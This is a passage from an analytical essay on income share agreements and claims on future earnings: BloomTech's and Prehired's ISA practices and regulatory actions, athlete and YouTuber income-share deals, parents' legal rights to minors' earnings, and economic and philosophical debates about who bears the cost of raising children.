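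The school's interest only partly matched the student's. The school gained nothing from a graduate who found good work in another field, and it collected no more in total from a graduate earning $120,000 than from one earning $90,000.

BloomTech signed more than 11,000 ISAs between 2017 and 2023, about as many in an average year as Purdue's programme signed in six years. It looked for people with little money and no coding experience, including restaurant and shop workers. In 2020, BloomTech said that nearly half of its students had enrolled without a college degree or professional accreditation, whereas the average student on a coding course has at least a bachelor's degree.

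### One placement rate for students, another for investors

From 2017 to 2019, BloomTech advertised that 86% of its students were hired within six months. After that it advertised rates of at least 71%. Its chief executive, Austen Allred, tweeted that one group had achieved 100%, then admitted in a private message that the group consisted of one student.

The company gave investors lower figures, based on more accurate methods. These were consistently closer to 50%, and the rate for 2020 graduates was only around 30% in the first half of 2021. A Bloomberg report quoted in LittleSis' *Lambda School and edly Income Sharing Agreement Marketplace have/had a generic relationship* puts the rate in one set of investor documents at 54%. Allred told investors that this was "basically at its bottom" and that recent rates were much higher. A representative added that the figure covered everyone who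 had finished the course, including people who had made little use of the careers service. That may explain part of the gap, but a student deciding whether to enrol needed a figure that covered everyone.

### How resale moved the risk

A school financed by ISAs has to pay its teachers long before graduates pay it anything. Wan (2019), in *Edly, a Marketplace for Income Share Agreements, Secures Seed Funding*, described how Edly helped schools get money sooner by selling the rights to future payments to investors. Class Central's *Are ISAs Affordable?* quotes New York Magazine's report that a hedge fund had bought half of Lambda School's ISAs for $10,000 each as recently as August 2018. The school also began selling ISAs through Edly in December 2019, according to a Verge article quoted in Slashdot's *Free Coding Bootcamp 'Lambda' Tries Selling Its Income-Sharing Agreements*.

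The CFPB found that BloomTech typically received $7,000 to $10,000 for each contract it sold, often soon after the student signed. These early sales brought in far more than graduates' payments on the contracts it kept.

The table shows how a sale at $10,000 changed the school's incentive. It assumes that each graduate with a qualifying job pays the average of $24,000 and that the others pay nothing. It leaves out the delay before payments arrive.

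| Share of students who get a qualifying job | School's average receipts if it keeps the contract | School's receipts if it sells | Investor's average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86%, as advertised until 2019 | $20,640 | $10,000 | +$10,640 |
| 71%, the lowest rate advertised later | $17,040 | $10,000 | +$7,040 |
| 50%, as reported to investors | $12,000 | $10,000 | +$2,000 |
| 30%, for 2020 graduates | $7,200 | $10,000 | −$2,800 |

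A school that keeps its contracts earns another $24,000 for each additional graduate it places. Once it sells a contract, it earns nothing more from that student, and the investor bears the loss if the student finds no job. The $10,000 sale price also fits the figures given to investors better than it fits the advertised ones. At that price, an investor breaks even when about 42% of students get qualifying jobs. A contract with an 86% chance of bringing in $24,000 should have been worth far more.

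Resale leaves some of the incentive in place, because investors will pay less for the next group of contracts if the last group did badly. But nobody knows how a student will do until a year or more after the school has been paid, and a fast-growing school can enrol several more groups of students before then.

Even a school that keeps all its claims can profit while most of its students fail to get qualifying jobs. Suppose it costs $8,000 to train each student and 40% get qualifying jobs. The school receives $9,600 per student on average and makes a profit of $1,600. Enrolling 1,000 more students at the same placement rate adds $1.6 million to its profit and leaves 600 more people without the job they trained for. Those students have only one career each, so they can't spread their risk as the school does over thousands of students. The CFPB found that BloomTech hoped to place 50% to 70%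 of its students eventually, but had acknowledged internally that it could become profitable by enrolling more people each month and placing fewer than half of them.

### The order of April 2024

The CFPB issued its order against BloomTech and Allred on 17 April 2024, and they agreed to it without admitting or denying the findings. The contracts counted as credit because students bought training and paid for it later, so the CFPB found that BloomTech had deceived students by advertising "No loans, no debt". It calculated an average finance charge of $4,000, the difference between the cash price and what people who completed their contracts had paid.

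BloomTech had also told students they would "Graduate Risk-Free". Under the contract, a graduate who missed one required payment, or failed to report a change in income, immediately owed the full $30,000 cap. Someone earning $50,000 who would otherwise have paid $17,000 in total could owe much more after one mistake, and could also face debt collectors and a damaged credit record.

The CFPB treated the promise of aligned incentives as both deceptive and abusive. It found the promise abusive, a finding it had not made against Better Future Forward, because BloomTech took unreasonable advantage of students who reasonably relied on it to act in their interests. Many former students said the promise had persuaded them to enrol. One of them, Milano, alleged in an *Arbitration Demand* that he would not have signed if he had known about the sales to investors or the true placement rate.

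BloomTech also violated the Holder Rule, a federal regulation, by leaving a required statement out of its contracts. The rule requires a seller's credit contracts to state that anyone who buys the contract is subject to the same claims and defences as the seller. This statement lets a student whom the school has cheated raise the cheating against an investor who demands payment.

The order permanently banned BloomTech from consumer lending and banned Allred from student lending for ten years. BloomTech had to pay a penalty of $64,235 and Allred $100,000. The CFPB would have imposed $5 million on each, but reduced the penalties after they showed they could not pay that much.

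The relief for students depended on their situation:

- BloomTech had to cancel the contracts of people who had graduated at least a year earlier and made no payment in the past twelve months.
- It had to remove the finance charge for some people who had been paying but did not have a qualifying job at more than $70,000. They had to have signed before the end of 2021 and graduated more than 18 months earlier.
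- Current students could leave and have their contracts cancelled, switch to a loan from another lender, or continue with the ISA after learning what it cost.

All three forms of relief applied only to contracts that BloomTech still owned. Students whose contracts it had sold got none, although the sales were central to the CFPB's case. BloomTech could also keep accepting tuition financed by other lenders. Under that arrangement, the school is paid upfront and the student must repay the loan even without a job in the field.

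The order appears to be unchanged, even though the CFPB has ended or weakened many others since early 2025. The CFPB's case page, *BloomTech Inc., d/b/a Bloom Institute of Technology or BloomTech*, mentions no amendment. The case is also missing from the list of terminated and modified orders in the CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025*, which runs to December 2025, and from a longer list, *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump’s CFPB*, which Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund published in July 2026. Most of the order's terms expire in April 2029. It is unclear how closely anyone is monitoring them, because the CFPB's *2025 Enforcement Lookback* lists students among several "deprioritized markets" in which it closed investigations.

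### Prehired's lawsuits

Prehired trained people to sell software. By 2019 it had raised its stated cash price to $15,000, but according to the Washington Attorney General's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2023), neither the cost nor the value of the course had risen to match. If so, Prehired did roughly what Ritter and Webber imagined a school might do once it could offer an ISA.

Students who could not pay in advance signed contracts for 12.5% to 16% of gross income. Payments lasted four to eight years or until they totaled $30,000, according to the CFPB's *Prehired, LLC, Prehired Recruiting, LLC, and Prehired Accelerator, LLC*. Prehired told students they would pay nothing until they had a job paying at least $60,000. At that salary, even 12.5% for four years comes to $30,000. A graduate who got and kept the promised job would therefore pay twice the 2019 cash price under any version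 of the contract.

The promise was false, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison sues for-profit educational provider for illegal student lending practices* (2023). Terms buried in the contract required people to pay even if they never found a job. In many cases, Prehired also raised their minimum payments without evidence that they were earning more. Such a contract gives the payer little of the protection an ISA is supposed to provide.

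Prehired signed more than 1,000 contracts and sent the unpaid ones to affiliated companies for collection. Between 27 January and 16 February 2022, it filed more than 280 lawsuits against former students in Delaware, where most of them did not live. It demanded $25,000 from each, or more than $7.2 million in total, by the CFPB's count. Delaware's attorney general wrote to the company in March. Prehired then dropped the lawsuits and began arbitration against the same borrowers, who had never agreed to arbitrate, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Enters $30M Stipulated Judgment Over Deceptive Student Loan Practices* (2023).

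Prehired's collectors also offered "settlement agreements" that they described as good for the borrower. Borrowers who signed gave up their legal claims against the company and agreed to fixed monthly payments for several years. The agreements replaced the obligation to pay a share of income with an ordinary debt, often for people whose training had not led to the job they expected.

Prehired filed for bankruptcy in September 2022. The CFPB and regulators from 11 states sued it in the bankruptcy court the following July, and the case ended with the *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2023) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware. The court found that Prehired had deceived students by telling them that the contracts were not credit and that repayment depended on their income. It cancelled every contract and banned the company from the business.

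The CFPB announced this as more than $30 million in relief, but about $27 million of that was the value of the cancelled contracts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB settles claims against operator of training program* (2023). The rest was a $4.25 million judgment to refund students' payments with interest. Prehired was unlikely to pay it, because the judgment was an unsecured claim and the company could no longer cover even the costs of its own bankruptcy. The court also imposed a $1 penalty. In another case, the CFPB explained that a $1 penalty allows it to compensate victims from a fund of penalties collected from other companies.

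### How much was the contract to blame?

A defender of ISAs can point out that many BloomTech graduates did well. People who completed their contracts had held qualifying jobs at $50,000 or more, and paying $24,000 over two years corresponds to a salary of about $70,600. For someone who had worked in a restaurant or a shop, that could be a very good return on nine months of study. Class Central's *Lambda School Woes*, though critical of the company, counts the minimum income as a safeguard. But nobody compared these graduates with similar people who did not enrol, so it is unclear how much of their pay was due to the course. An average for people who finished paying also leaves out everyone who never found a qualifying job.

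Better evidence for the defence is that the ISA reduced the harm from BloomTech's false placement rates. If BloomTech had advertised the same rates but financed everyone with fixed loans, the students it failed to place would have owed $20,000 plus interest. Under the ISA, they lost months of work and study but owed nothing, provided they followed the reporting rules.

Much of the harm in collection likewise came from replacing income-based payments with a fixed sum, as BloomTech's default clause and Prehired's settlements both did. *Fast Crimes at Lambda School*, a hostile history of the company, alleges that BloomTech also pursued graduates who had become legal assistants or mail carriers, although its contract covered only jobs related to the course.

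Resale did not change what students owed, and ordinary lenders sell loans too, but it did harm here because BloomTech had promised students that it would wait for its money. A school could raise cash and keep some of the incentive by selling a half share in every contract instead of selling half of its contracts outright. The school would still have about $12,000 that depended on each student's success, though it would have to tell students that it no longer held the full share.

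Other problems would remain even if an honest school kept every contract. BloomTech's payments jumped at the income threshold, as Australia's once did. During the payment period, a graduate earning between $50,000 and about $60,200 therefore kept less before tax than one earning just under $50,000. The school could also profit from a course that failed most of its students.

The bad selling was also partly connected to the contract. BloomTech told students that it made money only when they did, which gave them a reason to trust its other claims, including the placement rates. A school that demanded $20,000 in advance would have had a harder time persuading people that they did not need to check its claims.

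## Shares in the earnings of athletes and online creators

BloomTech capped a graduate's total payments at $30,000. Investors in athletes and online creators often set no cap. They buy a percentage of someone's income for decades or for life, and one very successful seller can make up for dozens who never pay. The lack of a cap brings these contracts closer to true equity in human capital.

### Fantex's athlete stocks

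In October 2013, a company called Fantex announced that it would sell the public shares tied to the income of individual athletes. It would use the money to pay each athlete a lump sum for a percentage of all future "brand income". According to Fortune (2013), brand income included team contracts, endorsements and later coaching pay, and Fantex's claim to it never expired. Investors could trade the shares only on Fantex's website.

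The first athlete to sign with Fantex, the American football player Arian Foster, agreed to sell 20% of his brand income for $10 million. Investors would have recovered their $10 million only after Foster earned $50 million. Fantex expected 75% of his brand income to come from contracts outside football that he had not yet signed, according to Fox Sports' *Wanna buy stock in Arian Foster?* The agreement ended in November 2015, a month after Foster tore an Achilles tendon, and Fantex withdrew the offering before the sale took place, as Udland reported in *Arian Foster isn't going public anymore*.

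Other offerings went ahead, including one for Mohamed Sanu, another football player, who received $1.56 million for 10% of his earnings. Investors bought 164,300 shares at $10 each. Fortune (2015) reported that the first dividend would be 20 cents a share, a total of about $33,000. A buyer would need 50 payments of that size to recover the purchase price. Sanu's shares had risen to $13 by then, but only one of the other four actively traded stocks was above $10.

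Investors in Fantex's athlete stocks owned shares in Fantex itself, not a claim on the athlete, at a price that was supposed to reflect one athlete's success (Fortune, 2015). They could therefore lose money if the company failed, even if their athlete did well. Fantex stayed small, with assets of about $74 million across all its athlete stocks in September 2016, and has since closed.

### Big League Advance and Francisco Mejía

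Big League Advance buys shares of income from baseball players in the minor leagues, where average pay in 2025 was between $20,430 and $36,580, according to the newsletter article *Big League Loan Sharks*. Michael Schwimer, a former major-league pitcher, founded the company in 2016. It expects to lose money on most of its players.

*Caught Looking! Using K Law to ꓘ Big League Advantage’s Unconscionable Contracts* (Salas, 2025) describes the terms of a few Big League Advantage (BLA) contracts that lawsuits have made public. BLA sets a price for each 1% of a player's future earnings, and the player chooses what percentage to sell but cannot negotiate the price. BLA's claim lasts 25 years and covers earnings from coaching and sports broadcasting as well as playing. The company also takes 2.5% of what players earn from their name and image, and one contract requires a player who reaches the major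 leagues to autograph 100 items a year for BLA.

A player who never reaches the major leagues owes nothing, except that anyone who retires for a reason other than injury within two years of signing must return the advance.

Francisco Mejía, a catcher from the Dominican Republic, sold 10% of his future earnings to BLA for $360,000 under three contracts in 2016. He sued in February 2018, arguing that the deal was unconscionable, meaning so one-sided that a court should not enforce it. Mejía had the equivalent of a ninth-grade education, and said BLA had approached him when his mother was ill and the family needed money for her treatment. He also said BLA had paid for his lawyer so that the contract could state he had one. In the lawsuit, he projected career earnings of $100 million, of which BLA would receive $10 million.

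According to Crasnick (2018), in *Padres catcher Francisco Mejia drops lawsuit over earnings cut*, BLA replied that Mejía's agents and their lawyers had reviewed the first contract over two weeks. It said that Mejía himself had asked for the second and third advances, and had approached the company for a fourth before he sued. Both sides agreed that no translator was present when he signed the second contract. In FanGraphs' *Michael Schwimer on Francisco Mejia and the Future for Big League Advance*, Schwimer said that Mejía's lawyer had negotiated BLA's share of endorsements down from 6% to 2.5%. This concession may be smaller than it sounds, since the American player Mark Zagunis signed at the same 2.5%.

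Mejía dropped the lawsuit after six months, apologised, and agreed to pay part of BLA's legal fees. Schwimer told FanGraphs that BLA had asked for the apology when settling its own claim against Mejía, so the apology is weak evidence of how BLA had treated him. No court ruled on whether the contract was fair.

### Fernando Tatis Jr. and the licence argument

Fernando Tatis Jr. was an 18-year-old minor leaguer in 2017 when he sold Big League Advance (BLA) 10% of his earnings for $2 million. In 2021, the San Diego Padres signed him for 14 years and $340 million, which makes BLA's share $34 million from that contract alone. Tatis stopped paying in 2024, and BLA began arbitration.

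Tatis sued in California in June 2025, arguing that the deal was a loan and was void because BLA lacked the licence California requires of lenders. In his complaint, quoted by Times of San Diego (2026), he says that BLA's representatives talked mainly about quick access to money at a restaurant dinner and did not explain the legal consequences. BLA calls the payment an investment, and the arbitrator agreed in September 2025. According to Particle.news' *Arbitrator Orders Fernando Tatis Jr. to Pay $3.74 Million*, the arbitrator described the money as risk capital because Tatis would have owed nothing if he had not reached the major leagues. The arbitrator awarded BLA $3.23 million in missed payments plus interest, fees and costs.

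Tatis asked a San Diego court to set the award aside. Judge Judy Bae refused on 22 May 2026 because he should have raised the licence argument before arbitration began (Courthouse News, *Tatís strikes out in fight against contract signed as a teen*). But she accepted that California law applied, even though Tatis had signed in the Dominican Republic and BLA is a Delaware company. His lawyer told Front Office Sports that the judge had also found that BLA could be considered a lender, and that Tatis would probably appeal (*Padres Star Fernando Tatis on Hook for Millions After Legal Setback*).

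The judge did not decide whether the contract was legal. A player who challenges BLA before going to arbitration could still argue that the contract is an illegal loan, but a promise with no balance is harder to classify as credit than Better Future Forward's contracts were.

### What a star pays when there is no cap

If Tatis's $340 million arrives in equal yearly amounts and BLA gets its first payment four years after the advance, BLA receives $2.43 million a year for 14 years. The total is 17 times the advance, and the implied interest rate is about 42% a year. The rate given in the lawsuit is 90%. Dividing BLA's $32 million gain evenly over the 17 years gives a similar figure, 94% of the advance per year, but this ignores how long BLA waits for most of the money.

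Either rate would be very high for an ordinary loan, but neither accounts for the players who pay nothing. BLA's first fund invested $26 million in 77 players. Tatis's $34 million would more than cover that, but most of it arrives many years later. Discounted at 12% a year, the low end of the returns Ritter and Webber found ISA investors wanted, his payments were worth about $11.5 million in 2017. To earn that return, the fund needs other players' payments to cover more than half of its investment.

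A cap on repayments would affect this business more than it would a student programme. Under Purdue's original cap of 2.5 times the advance, Tatis, the fund's best-known player, would owe $5 million, and the fund would receive $29 million less from him. When Delaware considered limiting investors' returns, Schwimer said a cap on the multiple could ruin the company. The state's legislature passed a bill in 2019 that would have limited such contracts to 15% of income and ended them with the athlete's career, but the governor never signed it. A Maryland bill that allowed up to 30% of income for 30 years died in committee.

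### Five percent of a YouTuber's income

Marina Mogilko runs three YouTube channels about language learning, business and her own life. In 2021, a group led by the venture capital firm Slow Ventures paid her $1.7 million for 5% of her income as a creator over 30 years. The deal covers advertising revenue, courses and any company she starts as a creator, as she explained in Creator Business Show's *Episode 018* (2022). It excludes her existing business, LinguaTrip, and ordinary investments such as shares she buys for herself.

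The investors get their money back when 5% of her income adds up to $1.7 million. Over 30 years, that takes an average of $1.13 million a year. If the investors also require a return, the income she needs is

$1.7 million / (0.05 × A)

where A is the same annuity factor as in Friedman's scheme. The table assumes a steady income, and its last column shows what happens if she stops after ten years.

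| Return the investors require | Yearly income needed for 30 years | Yearly income needed if she stops after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.13 million | $3.40 million |
| 5% | $2.21 million | $4.40 million |
| 10% | $3.61 million | $5.53 million |
| 20% | $6.83 million | $8.11 million |

If her income grows by 5% a year and the investors require a 10% annual return, it needs to start at about $2.26 million a year, instead of the $3.61 million needed without growth.

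Mogilko and the investors set the price by estimating her income in several possible futures. In one she gave up making videos to become a scientist, in another she kept growing at her current pace, and in a third a Netflix or book deal made her a superstar. They discounted each estimate and weighted it by the probability of that future.

The result is very sensitive to the probability of the rarest case. Suppose she has a 50% chance of quitting at once, a 45% chance of earning $2 million a year for 30 years, and a 5% chance of earning $54 million a year. At a 10% discount rate, 5% of that income is worth $1.7 million. Raising the chance of stardom from 5% to 6%, and lowering the chance of quitting to 49%, adds about $250,000 to the price, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within one percentage point.

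### Can the seller tell whether the price is fair?

The prices in these deals vary widely. The last column ignores the delay before the investor gets paid.

| Seller | Payment | Share sold | Price of each 1% | Income at which the investor recovers the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arian Foster (cancelled) | $10 million | 20% | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Marina Mogilko | $1.7 million | 5% | $340,000 | $34 million |
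| Fernando Tatis Jr. | $2 million | 10% | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Mohamed Sanu | $1.56 million | 10% | $156,000 | $15.6 million |
| Francisco Mejía | $360,000 | 10% | $36,000 | $3.6 million |
| Mark Zagunis | $206,661 | 14% | $14,761 | $1.5 million |

Tatis got more than five times as much as Mejía for each 1% of his future earnings, although Mejía was also a top prospect. BLA may have had good reasons for the difference, but a player had little way of checking them.

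Students usually know more about their prospects than funders do, but in baseball the investor may know more than the player. BLA uses its own statistical model to look for players others have overlooked, and in 2018 at least three-quarters of its clients had been outside the top 300 prospects when they signed. If the model works, BLA finds players who are worth more than they or anyone else realise, and those who accept its price have no similar forecast of their own.

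Mogilko was much better placed, since she already had a business and an audience. She negotiated for six months, and the talks started over after her accountant pointed out that the first version would raise her taxes. Even so, she said much of a 30-year deal rested on trust, because nobody could predict everything that might happen.

Salas argues that Delaware courts should throw out BLA's contracts with Latin American players, who make up at least half of its clients. His strongest argument is that players signed with little schooling, urgent family needs and no independent lawyer. His argument about the price is weaker, because he compares what BLA collects from successful players with what it advanced to them, and does not count the advances it loses on everyone else.

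### The sellers' case

Minor leaguers get the money when it is most useful. Field Level Media recalls that Tatis once praised the deal for letting him hire a personal trainer. Better food, housing and coaching may also improve a player's chances of reaching the major leagues.

The arrangement can be worth having even if it costs the player money on average. A player with a 5% chance of earning $50 million and a 95% chance of never reaching the major leagues might sell 10% of his earnings for $200,000. He would pay back $250,000 on average, $50,000 more than he receives. But if he fails, he keeps the $200,000, and if he succeeds, he still keeps $45 million of his earnings. If he had borrowed the $200,000 instead, he would owe it with interest even if he failed, and would have no major-league salary to pay it from.

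The investor can bear this risk more easily. A fund with 100 such players advances $20 million and can expect about five successes, which bring in $25 million.

Schwimer described a former client who phoned him in tears after Mejía sued. A team had released the player, who had used part of BLA's money to return to university and get a degree. He feared that if Mejía won and the contracts became void, he would have to pay the money back. Schwimer had an obvious interest in telling this story, but the fear was reasonable, because a ruling that freed a star from paying could also make players who failed repay what they had received.

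### What the investors control

The investors in these deals got little say over how people worked, despite Oei and Ring's concern about part-ownership of a person. BLA does not restrict how players spend the advance. Mogilko called her investors "pretty much hands-off" and said they introduced her to useful people but did not direct her videos. Slow Ventures' founder, Sam Lessin, said the deal was "def not indentured servitude", according to the Vice article *A Former Facebook VP Thinks Investing in Humans Is the Future* (2021).

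The shares in these deals ran from 5% to 20%, and the investors' claims grew mainly by lasting longer and covering more kinds of income, whereas Schwartz had expected larger shares and more control. A BLA player who retires at 27 and becomes a coach still owes a percentage of his coaching pay. If he sold 10% and earns $20 million over 20 years of coaching, he pays up to $2 million of it. He can avoid this only by leaving baseball, which may be the only work he knows.

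BLA's contracts put pressure on players in two ways. A player who retires early must return the advance, so one who has spent the money has a strong reason to keep playing for two years, even if he would rather stop. Collecting payments can also give the company control over players. Mejía alleged that BLA employees came to his house unannounced to collect about $10,000 and threatened to bar him from playing if he refused, according to FanGraphs' *Francisco Mejia, Big League Advance, and “Perry Mason Moments”*. He later said, in a statement that was part of the settlement, that his dealings with the company had been professional and respectful.

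Slow Ventures has since turned to companies that creators start. Tubefilter's *Slow Ventures invests in creator companies* (2024) describes investments of $500,000 to $2 million, including one in a literary business founded by the YouTuber John Fish. An ordinary shareholder has no claim on what a company's founder earns after leaving.

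## Parents' claims on their children's earnings

Parents decide to have a child and then pay for its upbringing for years, whereas students, baseball players and YouTubers already exist when they sell a share of their income. American parents cannot charge the child for that upbringing when it turns 18, but the law has long given them a claim on what the child earns before then.

### The right to a minor's wages

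Under the common law, a father who supported a minor child could keep the child's wages. California still has a version of this rule in *Family Code section 7500*, which entitles the mother and father equally to their child's "services and earnings". The state's provisions on *Support Of Minor Child* (2010) also make them equally responsible for the child's upkeep. California's *Effect Of Emancipation* (2009) ends both the parents' right to the earnings and the child's right to support when a minor is emancipated, which means that the law treats them as an adult for most purposes.

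Parents can claim 100% of a minor child's earnings, with no income threshold and no payment cap. A teenager with a summer job may never notice this claim, because under California's *§ 7503* (1993) the employer pays the minor until a parent tells the employer that they claim the wages.

The claim is still much narrower than a debt. It ends at adulthood, and a child who has never worked owes nothing then, however much the parents spent raising them. The parents' duty of support can last longer than their claim. They must keep supporting an unmarried 18-year-old who attends high school full time and is not self-supporting, until that child finishes the twelfth grade or turns 19.

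*Who owns Children and does it Matter?* (Schoonbroodt and Tertilt, 2009) traces the decline of parents' power over their children from Roman law, under which a father could sell or pawn a child. American parents could once hire their children out as indentured servants. In 1793, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a parent could bind a child to someone who would teach the child a trade, but not simply as a servant. Under this ruling, the parent could benefit from the child's work only as part of preparing the child for later life.

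Every state had made schooling compulsory by 1929, and bans on child labour covered the whole country by 1938. Parents kept their right to a minor's wages, but these laws eliminated most of those wages.

### Jackie Coogan's money

Unlike most working children, a child film actor could earn a fortune. Jackie Coogan became famous at six in Charlie Chaplin's *The Kid* (1921) and earned an estimated $3 million to $4 million as a child. He expected to receive the money when he turned 21 in 1935, but his mother and stepfather kept it. He sued them in 1938, but his case was weak because California law gave a minor's earnings to the parents, and he recovered only about $126,000.

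California passed the first Coogan law the following year. Judges who approved a child performer's contract could order part of the pay to be put into savings, but they did not have to, and many contracts never went before a judge. A reform that took effect in 2000 closed most of these gaps. Earnings from entertainment contracts now belong to the child, and Section 7500 no longer gives parents any right to them. The employer must pay 15% of the child's gross earnings into a trust.

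A child who earns $200,000 from a television series therefore has $30,000 in the trust at 18. The other $170,000 also belongs to the child but is not held in trust. Taxes and agents' fees come out of it, and parents who manage it badly can still lose the rest.

The Coogan law relies on an employer to make the deposit, so it doesn't work when the parents run the business. Families who film their children for YouTube or TikTok receive the advertising money themselves, usually without any contract with the child. Illinois was the first state to address this, with a law that took effect in July 2024. If a child appears in at least 30% of a family's paid video content over a month, the parents must set aside a percentage of the earnings equal to at least half the percentage of the content that includes the child. For example, parents who earn $100,000 from videos in which the child appears 60%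 of the time must save at least $30,000 for the child. California followed in 2025 with a similar rule and extended the 15% trust to minors who make online content themselves.

Both states still depend on parents to count the minutes and make the deposits. A child whose parents ignore the rule may have to sue them after growing up, as Coogan did.

Adult children can also owe their parents money. England's Poor Law of 1601 required people to support poor parents, and so did Napoleon's civil code. France and California still have such duties. In 2012, a Pennsylvania court held a man liable for his mother's nursing home bill of about $93,000. Under these laws, what a child owes depends on what the parent needs and what the child can afford, not on what the parent spent raising the child. A parent who paid for private schools and retires in comfort therefore has no claim.

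### Who should pay for a childhood?

Friedman proposed that trainees repay the cost of vocational training out of their later earnings. For general schooling, he would ideally have charged the parents, with exceptions for those who could not afford it. That would "equalize the social and private costs of having children", because people who decide to have a child would bear more of the cost of that decision. Friedman thought this might noticeably affect family size. He suggested that richer parents had fewer children partly because they expected to spend more on educating each one.

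Friedman accepted public payment for schooling because families differ too much in income and number of children for a uniform charge to work. A government can make someone sell a building they can't afford to keep safe, but he did not want it to take children from parents who could not pay for school.

Friedman did not count children among the "responsible" individuals whose free choices he wanted to protect. He treated parents as responsible for them, though he admitted that this rested largely "on expediency rather than principle". An adult who trains as a dentist chooses the investment and receives the higher pay, whereas a six-year-old who is taught to read did not choose the lessons, and some of the benefit goes to their fellow citizens.

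*The Family and the State* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) comes closer to making the child pay, but through taxes. Suppose $10,000 of schooling raises a child's later earnings by $25,000 in present value. If the child could promise to repay $12,000, the parent and the child would both gain. A rich parent who plans to leave the child $100,000 doesn't need the promise, because they can spend $10,000 on school and leave $88,000 instead. A parent with nothing to leave can't do this, and a six-year-old can't make a binding promise, so poorer families may spend too little on schooling even when everyone would gain from more.

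Governments can reproduce the missing agreement by taxing working adults to pay for schools, then taxing the grown children to pay those adults' pensions. Becker and Murphy argue that the children gain enough from public spending on them to pay for the pensions. Because this exchange is between generations, it fits individuals only roughly. Someone whose school taught them little pays the same tax rate as everyone else, and people who never raised a child also draw pensions. Even if a generation gained overall, that doesn't show that any of its members agreed to the exchange.

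### What it means to have too few children

Becker and Murphy's point that children cannot commit to repaying their parents also matters before a child is born. In *Property rights and efficiency in OLG models with endogenous fertility* (2014), Schoonbroodt and Tertilt ask what happens if parents pay the cost of having a child but have no claim on the child's later earnings.

Their opening example makes strong assumptions. Parents live for two periods, middle age and old age, and can work only in the first. They care only about their own consumption. Production in the second period requires both capital from the parents' savings and labour from their children. If children keep all their wages, parents have no reason to pay to raise them. With nobody to work in the second period, the parents' savings are useless and they have nothing to consume in old age.

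If parents can take an amount ω from each child's wages, and a child costs θ, then each dollar spent on a child returns ω/θ. Parents will have children until this equals the return on ordinary savings. The table gives an example in which each parent has an income of 120 and invests half of it for old age, a child costs 20, and workers receive two-thirds of what the economy produces.

| Parents' share of each child's wage | Children per parent | Parent's consumption in old age | What each child keeps |
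|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 10% | 0.5 | 51 | 154 |
| 25% | 1 | 94 | 94 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 150 | 50 |

A population stays the same size when each parent has one child. As parents' share of their children's earnings rises, parents have more children and are better off in old age, but each child keeps less, partly because wages fall as workers become more plentiful.

Real parents usually want children for their own sake. In the full model, parents therefore care about how many children they have and how well those children live, and each generation decides how many to have. The law sets a minimum that parents must leave to each child. This minimum can be negative, meaning parents may take some of the child's wages. Schoonbroodt and Tertilt prove that the number of children is efficient if the minimum never forces parents to give more, or take less, than they would have chosen. If it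 does, there are too few children. A rule that children own their wages doesn't affect parents who planned to leave an inheritance anyway.

Economists usually call an outcome inefficient if a change could make someone better off and nobody worse off. That test doesn't work when the change affects who exists, so Schoonbroodt and Tertilt use two substitutes, A-efficiency and P-efficiency. A-efficiency compares only people who are alive in both outcomes. By this standard, there are too few children if having more could make at least one of those people better off and none worse off. P-efficiency also counts everyone who might have been born, and Schoonbroodt and Tertilt combine it with the assumption that being alive is always better than not being born.

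"Too few" therefore means only that extra births could make some existing people better off and none worse off. It doesn't imply that the population is shrinking or that the extra people would have good lives. Suppose parents in the table can take 25% of wages, and one of them has a second child. That child costs 20 and produces about 126. The parent takes 60 of this instead of the usual 31 and leaves the child 66, while the first child still keeps 94. A-efficiency counts this as an improvement because the parent is better off and the first child is no worse off. It would do so even if the second child kept almost nothing.

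Pérez-Nievas (2023), in *Efficiency with endogenous population growth*, objects to this. He proposes that adding a person should not count as an improvement if that person is worse off than others of the same generation who would have lived anyway. In the example, the second child gets 66 and the first gets 94, so adding the second child would not count as an improvement. Under this rule, many outcomes that Schoonbroodt and Tertilt call inefficient are efficient, and governments need not reduce children's rights except in economies that have built up too much capital. He adds that the improvements Schoonbroodt and Tertilt describe require some children to have fewer rights than their siblings. If a government instead cut every child's rights equally, some generations, and possibly most, could be worse off.

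The disagreement is about how to value lives that might not happen, and neither side's mathematics can settle it. It is harder to dispute Schoonbroodt and Tertilt's narrower point about incentives, that people who pay to create someone and receive none of the benefit will, other things being equal, create fewer people. They also note that a student could in principle borrow and bear the whole cost of an education, but no child can bear "the costs of producing itself".

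How much this matters in practice is less certain, because the model assumes that grown children work the same amount however much their parents take. De Silva's evidence from Australia suggests that some would work less. The model also leaves out differences between children, so no parent in it risks spending a lot on a child who earns little.

Schoonbroodt and Tertilt do not conclude that parents should get their old powers back. A pension that rises with the number of children would solve the problem, whereas an ordinary state pension would not, because people receive it whether or not they have raised any future taxpayers. Payments to parents at each birth, financed by government borrowing and taxes, would also solve it. Children born under this policy would help repay the debt through their taxes, but they would owe it to the state rather than to their own parents.

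Friedman thought people might have too many children if taxpayers covered the cost of school, while Schoonbroodt and Tertilt think they might have too few if the children keep their wages. Both effects can occur at once, and their net effect depends on how much of the cost and how much of the benefit go to people outside the family.

### What creators owe

So far this section has treated the child as someone who receives a benefit and might pay for it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) that creators may instead owe something to the child.

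Shiffrin distinguishes between preventing a harm and providing a benefit. A rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm to save them from drowning, because the alternative is worse. It would be wrong to break the same person's arm to give them a better memory, even if the memory were worth more to them than the arm. In her best-known example, a rich man who cannot contact the people on a nearby island drops gold bars on it from a plane. One bar breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be better off overall, since the gold is worth millions, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man still owes him compensation and an apology.

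Creating a person resembles dropping the gold. Nobody suffers by not being created, so creating someone gives them a benefit rather than saving them from harm. Existence also brings pain, hard choices, bereavement and death, and the new person cannot agree to any of them. Shiffrin thinks that people who have children take on a liability for the burdens they impose, though she does not conclude that having children is always wrong.

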